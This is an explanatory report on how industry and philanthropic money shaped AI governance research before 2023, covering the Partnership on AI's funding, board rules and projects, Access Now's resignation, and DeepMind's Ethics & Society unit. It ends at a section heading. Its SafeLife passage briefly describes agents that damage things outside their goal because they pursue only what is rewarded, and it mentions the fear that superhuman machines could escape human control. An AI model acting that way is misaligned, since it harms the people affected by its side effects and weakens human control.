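# Industry-funded AI policy research before 2023 and its effect on governance agendas

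## Who paid for AI governance research before 2023

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and practices that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence, including laws, treaties, industry standards, professional norms and companies' internal rules. Before 2023 the field was small. A handful of private donors paid for research on how societies might govern very powerful future systems, and technology companies building AI paid for a good deal of policy work. People in the field still disagree about whether the companies' money made up for a shortage of independent funding or drew researchers toward subjects that suited the companies.

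In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) distinguished AI governance from the related technical field of AI safety. AI safety deals with how engineers build a system, while AI governance deals with the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. For example, a method for making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is safety research, while a study of whether the law should require such refusals, and who would check compliance, is governance research.

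### Two agendas

Most governance questions concern either responsible deployment or catastrophic risk. Responsible deployment covers systems in use or close to it, including how an employer can find out whether a hiring program marks down women and what a company should have to disclose about the data it used to train a product. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Researchers might ask how rival states could verify that neither is skipping safety tests in a race to build stronger systems, or what would stop a government from using AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove.

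Dafoe's agenda covers four sources of catastrophic risk: totalitarian rule that AI makes durable, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a slower process in which competition forces everyone to give up things they value in order to keep up. Only the third involves machines with the wrong goals, so a paper on surveillance or arms control can belong to this agenda without mentioning superintelligence.

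Misuse concerns both people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term effects. If a laboratory must decide whether to publish a model that writes fluent text, the first group will think of fraud and propaganda, while the second will see the decision as practice for handling a later model that could help a stranger make a pathogen. The two groups might write much the same paper on release rules. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an early 2022 overview of work motivated by AI's very long-term effects, includes among its examples advice on publishing research responsibly from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded.

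*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) objects to the usual labels for the two agendas, "near-term" and "long-term", because they combine four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they are. An algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations, which would make it near-term in its technology but long-term in its effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this area, the longer-run effects of systems that exist or soon will, and thought the field had neglected it partly because neither label fits. Sorting papers by the kind of harm they study instead of by time frame removes some of the confusion, but any count of who studied what before 2023 still depends partly on judgment.

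The labels also marked two camps that were on poor terms. Some people on the near-term side called the long-term worries overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the other side thought their own problems dwarfed everything else. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, called this framing unhelpful and often misplaced, since different risks require much of the same work. Co-authorship records suggest that the camps still mostly worked apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. Only 609 of the papers mixed the two. Most of these conferences publish technical research, half of the period falls after 2022, and the sorting depends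 on keywords, so the findings are at best indirect evidence about governance scholars before 2023. They do make it plausible that money could support one agenda with little effect on the other.

### The independent funders

Few independent funders (foundations, donors or public bodies that do not sell AI) supported work on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* ranks Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends mainly Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, as probably the largest funder of research on risks from advanced AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, as the second largest. A third large source, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Even the best-known specialist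 institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, had few backers. By July 2022, the EA Forum's entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* listed funding from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, with by far the most coming from Open Philanthropy.

Governance was also a smaller concern for these donors than technical safety. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a movement that worked predominantly on technical safety and shifted a large portion of its effort to policy only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* gives a rough guess that around 60 people, including company staff as well as academics, were working on AI governance out of concern for the very long run.

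Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* shows most clearly what an independent funder wanted from the field. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the programme, wrote it in late 2020. A footnote lists all 37 grants the foundation had made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance. By Muehlhauser's rough estimate, 22 of them went almost entirely to governance work. The foundation, the leading donor in this area, made 14 of those 22 grants in 2020 and eight in the previous five years. These counts don't reflect the size of the grants, and one grant to found a research centre can be larger than a dozen small ones combined. Many of the recipients were universities and Washington think tanks, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

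The foundation favoured four kinds of work:

- research into how AI might develop and which policies would help, such as GovAI's;
- research and advocacy for the few goals it had come to trust, chiefly better ways of gaining strong assurance that an advanced system will behave as intended;
- scholarships and careers advice, to bring capable people into the field;
- training and advice for governments and companies, especially on technological competition between great powers.

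It held back elsewhere because of what Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty", or doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave less time to prepare.

Muehlhauser gave an example of how such doubt lowers the value of a grant. A $1 million grant might have a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If a third of the "nothing" cases turn out to be harmful, so that there is a 20% chance of losing 100 units, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, even though success is still twice as likely as harm. The foundation wanted a high return on every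 grant, so a drop like this was often enough to rule a project out. Muehlhauser had met the problem more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas.

Muehlhauser added that relatively few people in AI governance shared the foundation's focus on transformative AI. He thought their reasons were understandable, since the issues were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and might be impossible to forecast or act on until later. This was one official's informed impression, and it fits the estimate of 60 people. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending varied with available staff time and, above all, with the opportunities it could find, so part of what was missing was people with projects it thought worth backing, not just money. A company could ease a shortage of money by paying salaries, but to ease the shortage of people with such projects it would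 have had to train new researchers or help work out which policies were worth pursuing.

Muehlhauser's examples of useful work in the review include several reports from OpenAI, and they were chosen whether or not Open Philanthropy had paid for them. The foundation had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, so this praise did not come from a complete outsider. Muehlhauser also promised money for work on immediate, tractable problems when that work seemed likely to improve the long-run outcome, so a donor's motive is a poor guide to the topic of the research it funds.

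The dependence on one donor has continued since 2023. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that much of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, and that other donors could correct its blind spots.

### What counts as company money

Company money means funds from a technology firm's own budget, whether they arrive as salaries, gifts, membership dues or grants. It reached AI policy research by four routes:

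1. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, with Google's subsidiary DeepMind, founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for working out good practice that DeepMind (2016) announced that September and to which, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, the founders pledged an undisclosed sum over several years.
2. DeepMind opened a research unit of its own in October 2017, on the ground, as Legassick and Harding (2017) put it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work.
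3. AI companies, OpenAI among them, put policy researchers on their own payrolls.
4. Companies made grants to universities and sponsored the conferences where academics presented their results.

OpenAI fits the definition of an industry funder only from 2019. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and other donors, and Open Philanthropy later added $30 million. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm that could take outside investment. Donors therefore paid for the policy papers its staff wrote before then, although those staff already worked for an organisation trying to build the technology they were writing about. Whether company budgets filled a gap depends on who supplied the money, but the employer may matter more than the donor in whether research leaned in some direction. The early OpenAI papers are as relevant to that second question as the later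 ones.

Founders' private gifts need a separate category because they are not company money, but donors who hold shares in AI companies are not wholly independent either. In 2015, Musk gave $10 million of his own money to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Gifts from the fortunes that Moskovitz made at Facebook and Asana, and Tallinn at Skype, were also personal. But Campos and Schiff recount that Thiel was both the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the danger of human extinction from AI, and the first investor in DeepMind.

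### Four possible answers

If company money filled the gap, company-funded researchers should have produced a fair amount of work on transformative AI and catastrophic risk, and that work should have been additional, meaning that nobody would have done it without the money. The second condition is much harder to check. Campos and Schiff explain the reasoning, which is standard among these donors, with an imaginary researcher called Alice. The effect of a grant to Alice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, when the money might have gone to someone else or ten other teams might have reached the same result. By this test, a company adds no research when it hires a GovAI scholar to write the same papers that scholar would have written at Oxford.

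Critics and defenders of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI have long disagreed about its effect. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so raised the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in how much attention OpenAI gave to safety. Both positions depend on what would have happened without the grant, which cannot be observed.

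If company money steered the field, researchers should have switched subjects after taking it, or begun to choose different subjects from comparable colleagues who did not take it. Companies might also have blocked or softened papers on awkward topics. People and attention should have moved from catastrophic risk to responsible deployment because that was where the jobs were.

Even if company-funded papers focused heavily on deployment, that would not show that the funding steered researchers away from catastrophic risk. Firms with products on the market have their own reasons to study fairness, privacy and documentation, and they may have paid for that work without affecting research on catastrophic risk. In that case, the small group concerned with catastrophic risk would have kept about the same size, with mostly the same members and donors. Records of who moved where, and when, might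 help distinguish between these explanations, but the mix of topics at a single point in time cannot.

Industry funding could also fill a gap in research and steer the field at the same time. A company could hire ten people to study catastrophic risk who would otherwise have found no job in the field, and still discourage them from asking whether it should be building the technology at all. Evidence of this would be a body of new work that consistently omits that question.

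At DeepMind and OpenAI, at least, company money could have pulled researchers toward studying catastrophic risk as easily as away from it. Both companies set out to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or outdo people across most kinds of work, and both had close ties to the circle of donors and researchers who feared it. A reader commenting on *The longtermist AI governance landscape* thought that staff with long-run motives were a minority at both companies, but relatively more common there than at CSET, an institute funded by Open Philanthropy. Critics on the ethics side complain that talk of existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention from people whom AI is already harming, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument".

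## The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is the easiest of the four routes to follow in figures, because American nonprofits must file public annual accounts. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, described the plan on the day of the launch. Each of the five firms would have a seat on a ten-member board, with someone from DeepMind taking Google's, and people from universities and nonprofits would fill the rest. Apple joined soon afterwards, bringing the number of companies on the board to six.

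The companies announced what the Partnership would study before they had filled the nonprofit seats. Their list covered ethics, fairness and inclusivity, transparency and privacy, collaboration between people and AI systems, and reliability and robustness. They also said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. The list did not mention catastrophic risk, although work on reliability and robustness could include some of it. Parloff thought the venture was meant partly to calm public fears of AI, some of which he considered irrational or at least premature, including the fear of runaway superhuman machines.

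### Money in and out

ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* reproduces the main figures from the organisation's federal tax returns. In millions of dollars, they are:

| Year | Revenue | Contributions within revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
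| 2020 | 7.72 | 7.30 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 6.03 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 5.76 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| Total | 44.17 | 42.93 | 36.03 | |

(Contributions slightly exceed revenue in 2021 because the Partnership lost money on a sale of assets.)

From 2017 to 2022, the Partnership took in about $44.2 million and spent about $36.0 million. It raised $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million in its first two years, then ran a deficit every year from 2019. At the end of 2018, its net assets equalled nearly two years of spending at the 2019 rate, so a company could not have shut it down quickly by withdrawing funding. By the end of 2022, they equalled about one year's spending.

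Not all of the Partnership's revenue came from companies. It earned about $850,000 in total from rent in 2020 and 2022, and another $350,000 for services in 2022. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists grants of $1 million in 2017, $5,000 in 2019, $800,000 in 2020 and $750,000 in 2022. Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society* lists $200,000 in December 2020, and the Ford Foundation gave another $250,000 in October 2022. Together, the two foundations gave $3.0 million. An older Partnership funding page also lists Luminate, Pivotal Ventures, the Knight Foundation and the Sloan Foundation as funders. Companies therefore gave at most about $40 million, and probably less.

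The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists 14 large contributors, who gave between $300,000 and $1.1 million each and together supplied $7.05 million of that year's $7.29 million in contributions. The public copy omits their names, so it is hard to tell how much of the money came from companies. Seven of them gave exactly $400,000, which looks like a standard rate for large companies, but a foundation could have given the same amount.

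The Partnership on AI reports that 53% of its revenue in 2025 was corporate and 47% philanthropic. The corporate share was probably higher at first, since multi-year grants from the six founding companies got the organisation started. The 2025 share is therefore a poor basis for estimating company funding in 2017–2022, for which it would give about $23 million. In 2017 the MacArthur grant was $1 million out of $7.45 million. If the six companies gave all the rest, they gave about $1.1 million each.

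### Who chose the topics

The Partnership on AI has rules meant to stop its corporate donors from controlling its work. Its *Transparency and Governance* gives the current wording, and the older page has nearly the same text. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. The main company gifts count as general operating support, meaning that the donor does not tie them to a particular project. Directors approve the overall research and strategic framework, but they do not decide the substance or results of individual projects, even when a recommendation goes against the founding companies' profits.

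These rules protect the staff's findings much better than their choice of topics. If the staff study a piece of software and conclude that courts should stop using it, a director whose employer sells that software has no say over the conclusion. But a new line of research, such as whether technology companies have grown too powerful, has to fit a framework that the board has approved. Because the seats are evenly split and the board votes by ordinary majority, the company directors cannot approve a framework by themselves, but they can block one by voting together. Critics compare company-funded AI ethics with the tobacco industry's research council because they worry that a donor who helps choose the questions does not need to interfere with the answers.

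The Partnership's rule that companies give general operating support limits their influence over research topics, because a company that funds the whole organisation cannot order a particular study. The accounts are consistent with the Partnership's description of its funding. At the end of 2020, only $1.3 million of its $12.0 million in net assets carried donor restrictions. But every for-profit member contributes annually, so a company that dislikes the direction of the work can stop paying, while a nonprofit member's departure would not cost the Partnership a comparable sum.

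There was at least one exception. The Partnership on AI's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) announced a research fellowship on diversity and inclusion that DeepMind would fund. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, presented the fellowship at the Partnership's annual meeting in London. The fellow later studied why women and members of minorities leave jobs in AI, a subject unflattering to the industry. Still, company money had gone to a chosen topic within responsible deployment.

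Foundations also earmarked money. Both Ford grants were for the Partnership's work on labour, while MacArthur's main grants were for general operations. The Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) describes a separate class of project funds, in which funder and staff agree on "explicit outputs and outcomes". Ford, an independent foundation, therefore had the clearest documented influence of any donor over the Partnership's work on labour.

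Whether the board was evenly split also depends on whether OpenAI counts as a company. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the 12 directors in 2017. Since the six companies held six seats, OpenAI must have been counted as a nonprofit, which was reasonable while donors funded it. The Partnership's annual report for 2020 lists OpenAI as an industry partner, but *Meeting the Moment* (2024), the report for 2023, lists it under civil society. The 2023 report names 14 directors, including one from OpenAI and seven from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. That board was evenly split only if the OpenAI director counted as a nonprofit representative; otherwise companies held eight seats to six.

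The Partnership also asked members outside the board to help identify topics. In 2020 only 17 of its 98 partners came from industry, while 52 were nonprofits, 26 were academic and three were from the media. But a membership that includes both Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) will favour subjects on which the two can agree, even if no company intervenes.

The Partnership published some awkward findings but was more reticent about what its members sold. In 2019 its staff interviewed organisations that used "explainable AI", meaning methods for showing why a system reached its output, and found that most used it to help their own engineers fix models, not to inform the people the models affected. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and the technology news site VentureBeat reported in October 2020 that the Partnership had produced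 an educational resource on the technology but taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, also told the site that the organisation had done no research and formed no steering committee on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies.

Company directors may have kept those subjects off the agenda, or the staff may have judged that such a mixed membership would never agree on them. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is right.

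### What it published before 2023

Most of the Partnership's work dealt with systems already in use. Its best-known early report, from April 2019, examined the risk-assessment tools that American courts use to help decide whether to hold or release a defendant. It described the tools as immature and set out minimum requirements they should meet before courts continued to use them.

A year later, in April 2020, the Partnership returned to the subject with a brief against a risk score called PATTERN. The US attorney general, William Barr, had told prison officials in March to consider the score when choosing which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. An earlier version of PATTERN had put 30% of white men in the lowest risk class but only 7% of African American men. The designers had also built the score to predict future arrests, which differ from future crimes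 and even more from crimes committed under home confinement.

Other work on fairness included a paper on a different legal approach to reducing algorithmic bias and a December 2021 white paper on the risks of collecting data about race and sex to test systems for bias.

A second group of projects concerned documentation. ABOUT ML, which began in 2019, aimed to make it standard practice across the industry to record how a machine-learning system was built and how people should use it. In September 2021, the Partnership released a revised reference document and a library of material for organisations that wanted to start documenting their systems.

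The Partnership asked more of companies in its labour projects. An agenda published in May 2021 called for "shared prosperity targets", criteria outsiders could check and AI companies would have to meet to show their products did not harm workers. Another paper that spring dealt with the people who label and clean training data, often for low pay. Staff from IBM, Intel, Microsoft and OpenAI attended the workshops that informed it, and the Partnership later presented the findings at internal meetings of several member companies.

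The Partnership oversaw a contest to build software that detects deepfakes and drew six recommendations from it in March 2020. Facebook and Microsoft took part in the contest. In June the Partnership published 12 principles for labelling manipulated images and video, written with the nonprofit First Draft. It also held meetings in Africa and South America with the human rights group WITNESS on who should have access to detection tools, since wide access helps journalists but also lets forgers test their fakes against them.

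The Partnership's programme on safety-critical AI was its work most closely related to catastrophic risk. The programme's stated aim was to develop norms and technical foundations for building and deploying AI safely. Its three main products were SafeLife, the AI Incident Database and recommendations on how to publish research.

SafeLife is an environment in which researchers train agents by trial and error and test whether they can do their tasks without damaging other things along the way. Such damage, called a side effect, can occur because an agent learns to pursue only what its designers reward. A warehouse robot rewarded only for moving boxes quickly, for example, gains nothing by steering around a vase. The Partnership began the project in its in-house laboratory in 2019 and opened a public leaderboard in October 2020 so that teams could compete to train less destructive agents.

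SafeLife is relevant to catastrophic risk because an agent that ignores everything outside its goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. But it is technical safety research, which independent donors already favoured, so it did little to address the shortage of governance work.

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports of AI failures that had caused harm or nearly done so. It was modeled on the accident records that aviation authorities keep to stop airlines from repeating one another's mistakes. A company about to release a translation service can search the database and find, for example, that police reportedly arrested a social media user after software translated "good morning" as "attack them". A safety regulator for much more powerful systems would probably want a similar database. But the database can record only failures that have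 already happened, and the Partnership's own examples come from policing and translation.

The Partnership's work on research publication has the best claim to be governance research on catastrophic risk. It dealt with what researchers should do when a result could help someone cause harm, a question OpenAI had raised in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages. In December 2020 the Partnership co-hosted a workshop on the oversight of new AI research at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In May 2021 it published a white paper with six recommendations, addressed to three groups in the research community, on how to anticipate malicious use, accidents and other unintended consequences. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had contributed to the paper, backed it in an editorial. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* counted the white paper's advice as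 part of its field.

By a rough count, the annual reports for 2019 to 2021 and the press coverage describe about 20 separate projects. Four came from the safety-critical programme (the three products and the workshop), and of those SafeLife and the work on publishing bear most directly on catastrophic risk. The number of projects is a poor measure of effort, since one may take a fellow three months and another a team three years. The tax return for 2020 doesn't show how spending was divided, because it puts all $5.3 million of programme spending under a single heading. The lists of best-paid staff are weak evidence that safety was a small part of the work, as the count also suggests. Those for 2020 to 2022 include heads of fairness, labour and inclusion but nobody with safety in their title, while the list for 2024 includes a head of AI safety.

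There is no sign that the company directors disliked the safety work. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who chaired the board, singled it out for praise in the Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020), mentioning the Incident Database and the work on publication. The Partnership moved further toward safety once others did. In October 2023, after consulting more than 50 experts and model providers, it issued guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. It still had the same kinds of funders and the same board rules, which makes it hard to argue that the funding arrangement itself had kept safety off the agenda. The timing also matches the shift toward policy that Campos and Schiff describe among independent donors after ChatGPT appeared.

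It is uncertain whether the earlier safety work needed the Partnership, since a university could have built SafeLife. The recommendations on publishing are more likely to have needed it, because they required rival companies, journals and academics to talk to one another, and the Partnership existed to arrange such conversations. The companies' gifts may have paid for something that a foundation grant to a single institute would not have, though the result was one white paper and the meetings behind it.

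### Access Now's resignation

The sharpest public criticism of the Partnership before 2023 came from a member, Access Now, an international organisation that defends human rights online. It resigned in October 2020 after about a year. When it joined, Access Now wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step, and that governments had to enforce existing safeguards and develop new, binding ones.

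One of Access Now's two main complaints in its resignation letter was about influence. It wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies or led them to consult civil society systematically.

The Partnership's members held radically different views, and their discussions produced little of use to an organisation with firm positions, such as Access Now. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody may pursue, instead of approaches based on ethics, risk management or supervised trials. It also wanted an outright ban on technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It accepted that the Partnership's work could not be brought into line with these positions,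 and said it would focus its efforts where governments were open to bans.

Access Now's resignation letter thanked the Partnership for "a good learning experience", although VentureBeat described the organization as resigning in protest. The letter did not accuse any company of suppressing a report or using its money to dictate one, and VentureBeat reported no such case either.

Lyons replied through VentureBeat that the Partnership was working closely with companies to change their behaviour and hoped to see results over the following year. It had been running programmes for only two years, and changing an industry's practice takes time. As evidence of progress, Lyons cited Facebook's and Microsoft's roles in the deepfake contest and said work on fairness had influenced other companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where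 it could have the most impact and was not always best placed to take a stance.

Joining a contest is weak evidence of changed behaviour, and nobody can check the conduct of companies that Lyons would not name. The Partnership later gave a better example, which names a company and a practice. Its report for 2023 credits OpenAI with committing to the Partnership's guidelines on the treatment of data workers while developing GPT-4, though this is the Partnership's own account of its success.

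Access Now may not have been the only group to leave. VentureBeat named Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch as members in October 2020, but neither is on the list of partners in the Partnership's annual report of February 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another critic of facial recognition, is on that list but not the 2023 one. The lists do not include reasons for any departures, which may have been as ordinary as a shortage of staff. The ACLU stayed, although it campaigned for bans on facial recognition.

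Access Now's complaint gives little support to the charge that company money crowded out catastrophic risk. Its dispute with the Partnership was entirely about systems in use, and whether to ban some of them or publish guidance on them. The complaint fits better with the charge of ethics-washing (a term Access Now did not use), which is that companies support ethics work to look responsible or to head off binding rules. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk were also members, including, in 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Membership did not require them to change their research, and nothing in the Partnership's reports or in the letter suggests that they did.

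The letter is indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk, because some proposals for reducing that risk also depend on red lines, such as a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model. The Partnership could not take a position on facial recognition because its members included both sellers of the technology and campaigners against them. It would probably have found it at least as hard to tell its largest donors when to stop training a model.

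## DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit

DeepMind already sat on the board of the Partnership on AI when it opened its own research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, on 3 October 2017. The unit let it pick the subjects, hire the researchers and decide which outsiders to pay, whereas in the Partnership it had to agree on subjects with rivals and campaigners. Legassick and Harding, who led the unit together, aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct AI's effects. They planned to fund research elsewhere as well as doing their own.

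The unit began with eight staff and aimed to have around 25 within a year, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017). Six unpaid outside "fellows" would advise it. DeepMind's year-end review, *2017* (2017), names five of them: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warns that machines far cleverer than people could escape human control; the climate specialist Christiana Figueres; the researcher James Manyika; and the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* counts nine partner institutions. DeepMind planned to work with academic groups including the AI Now Institute in New York, which studied AI's present social effects, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also studied longer-term effects.

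Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* lists the research themes as privacy and fairness, economic impact, governance and accountability, unintended consequences, AI values and morals, and other complex challenges. IBTimes UK described one theme as AI risks and their management. Catastrophic risk could have fitted under risk or values, and DeepMind would probably not have recruited Bostrom if it had wanted to avoid the subject. But the launch post's two examples of admired research, Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's work on AI's consequences for social systems, both dealt with AI already in use.

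DeepMind also had a secret ethics board, which Google reportedly agreed to set up when it bought the company in 2014. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) relayed a Guardian report that the board had convened in early 2016, but that its members and discussions remained a mystery. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told Wired UK that the board concentrated on artificial general intelligence, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away. In 2017, then, DeepMind's public unit drew its examples from the present, while the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe were left to a secret board. Outside researchers could not read the board's discussions or build on them.

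The unit launched a few months after a British regulator found that London's Royal Free hospital had broken data law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The timing left the unit open to accusations of ethics-washing. However, IBTimes UK reported that DeepMind had been preparing it for over 18 months, so the plan predated the ruling. The planning may still have started after the controversy did, since New Scientist had exposed the data-sharing in 2016.

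A more lasting objection concerned the unit's position inside the company. Within days of the launch, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics predicted in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* that the unit would be an important source of knowledge but would lack the independence needed to win public confidence.

### Grants without published sums

One of the unit's five principles covered funding. As Science Trends summarised it, research grants would be unrestricted, DeepMind would not try to influence the results of studies it commissioned, and outside collaborators would disclose any funding from the unit.

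Like the Partnership's rules, these terms protected researchers' conclusions but did less to limit the funder's choices. A company that wants favorable research can pick scholars who already agree with it. The terms also applied only to outsiders, and DeepMind kept control over what its own employees published.

DeepMind's published descriptions of its grants do not give enough information to estimate how much the unit gave away. *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* mentions unrestricted grants to "several universities" without naming them or giving any amounts. It names the Royal Society and the RSA, a British charity, as partners that DeepMind supported in holding public discussions and citizens' juries, but does not give amounts for that support either. The Partnership's tax returns, by contrast, allow at least a rough estimate of what companies paid.

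The best-documented university grant went to the Oxford Internet Institute. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, reported that DeepMind committed in 2017 to fund a project there on explainable and accountable algorithms and automated decisions in Europe. Sandra Wachter led the project from January 2018, and it also supported some of Brent Mittelstadt's work. The institute would not disclose the value of individual Google grants, and Williams gives no figure for DeepMind's. DeepMind described its support for Oxford as several "unrestricted donations", although it tied the money to a named project on its own website. Both descriptions could be accurate if the researchers had proposed the project themselves.

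Williams found two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability, published after the project began, that did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding. When Williams asked for papers that did acknowledge funding from Google or DeepMind, the institute produced four, all written or published in or after April 2019, more than a year into the project.

There is less reason to think that the money changed what they wrote. The institute replied that the pair's recent papers criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. In January 2017, before DeepMind funded them, they had also argued that European data law gave people no right to an explanation of a machine's decision, a position that worried other experts. The funding cannot have produced that view, though holding it might have made them more attractive to a technology company.

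### The citizens' jury

The RSA's project on automated decisions used a citizens' jury, in which a small, varied group of people question experts over several days and then agree on an answer to a policy question.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's first report, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard thanked DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme for its support. They listed five issues that "ethical AI" could cover: safety, malicious use, personal data, accountability for algorithms, and social and economic effects. The RSA chose to focus on automated decision systems (computer systems that make or inform decisions about a person or business), mainly because their use was spreading. Lenders had long used them for credit ratings, and public bodies were now trying them in policing and elsewhere.

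The RSA's final report, *Democratising decisions about technology*, says the charity agreed this focus with its advisory group. The group's nine members included people from Accenture and Samsung but nobody from DeepMind. According to the report, DeepMind commissioned the jury but had no part in devising or delivering it. However, the report's table of good practice says a commissioner should help set the question, so it is not entirely clear who first suggested the subject.

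The RSA started with a YouGov survey of 2,074 adults in April 2018. Only 32% knew that anyone used AI to make decisions, and 60% opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice. The RSA brought together 25 to 29 people from across England and Wales for four days between May and October. It asked them, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?"

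The jurors heard from 24 expert witnesses and worked through cases from recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. After each session the RSA summarised the discussion, and the jurors checked the summary at the start of the next. The RSA also held two workshops for young men from ethnic minorities, because it thought a jury resembling the whole population would drown out their experience.

Jurors' answers depended on the setting. They broadly supported AI in the National Health Service, which they trusted and knew to be short of resources, but worried that patient data might influence insurance decisions. They were warier of police use of facial recognition. In all the cases they wanted people involved in significant decisions, and in many they wanted the system to offer a prediction and a trained professional to decide. Their conditions included independent external audits, a legal requirement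 to explain decisions and a right of appeal.

A company hoping to prevent binding rules would not have asked for these conclusions. They had little effect on DeepMind in hiring or policing, which were not its main lines of business, but healthcare was more relevant to its work. By the end of 2017, it had agreements with four NHS trusts for Streams, an app that sends patient alerts to clinicians.

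The final report appeared in October 2019 with a toolkit for organisations that wanted to hold similar discussions. In its publicity for the report, the RSA warned that nobody should introduce AI solely to cut costs. The report's acknowledgements and its annex on the partnership give no figure for DeepMind's contribution. Jurors who attended every session received £355 each, which would come to about £10,300 for a full group of 29. Witnesses, hotels, facilitation and staff were additional costs.

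One juror asked whether machine learning was going to end up "Terminator-style". The RSA later wrote that the process seemed to have calmed some of the "more alarmist concerns". The jurors considered cases about job applicants, patients and suspects, which gave them little basis for judging that fear, so their reassurance is poor evidence about catastrophic risk.

### What DeepMind's ethicists published

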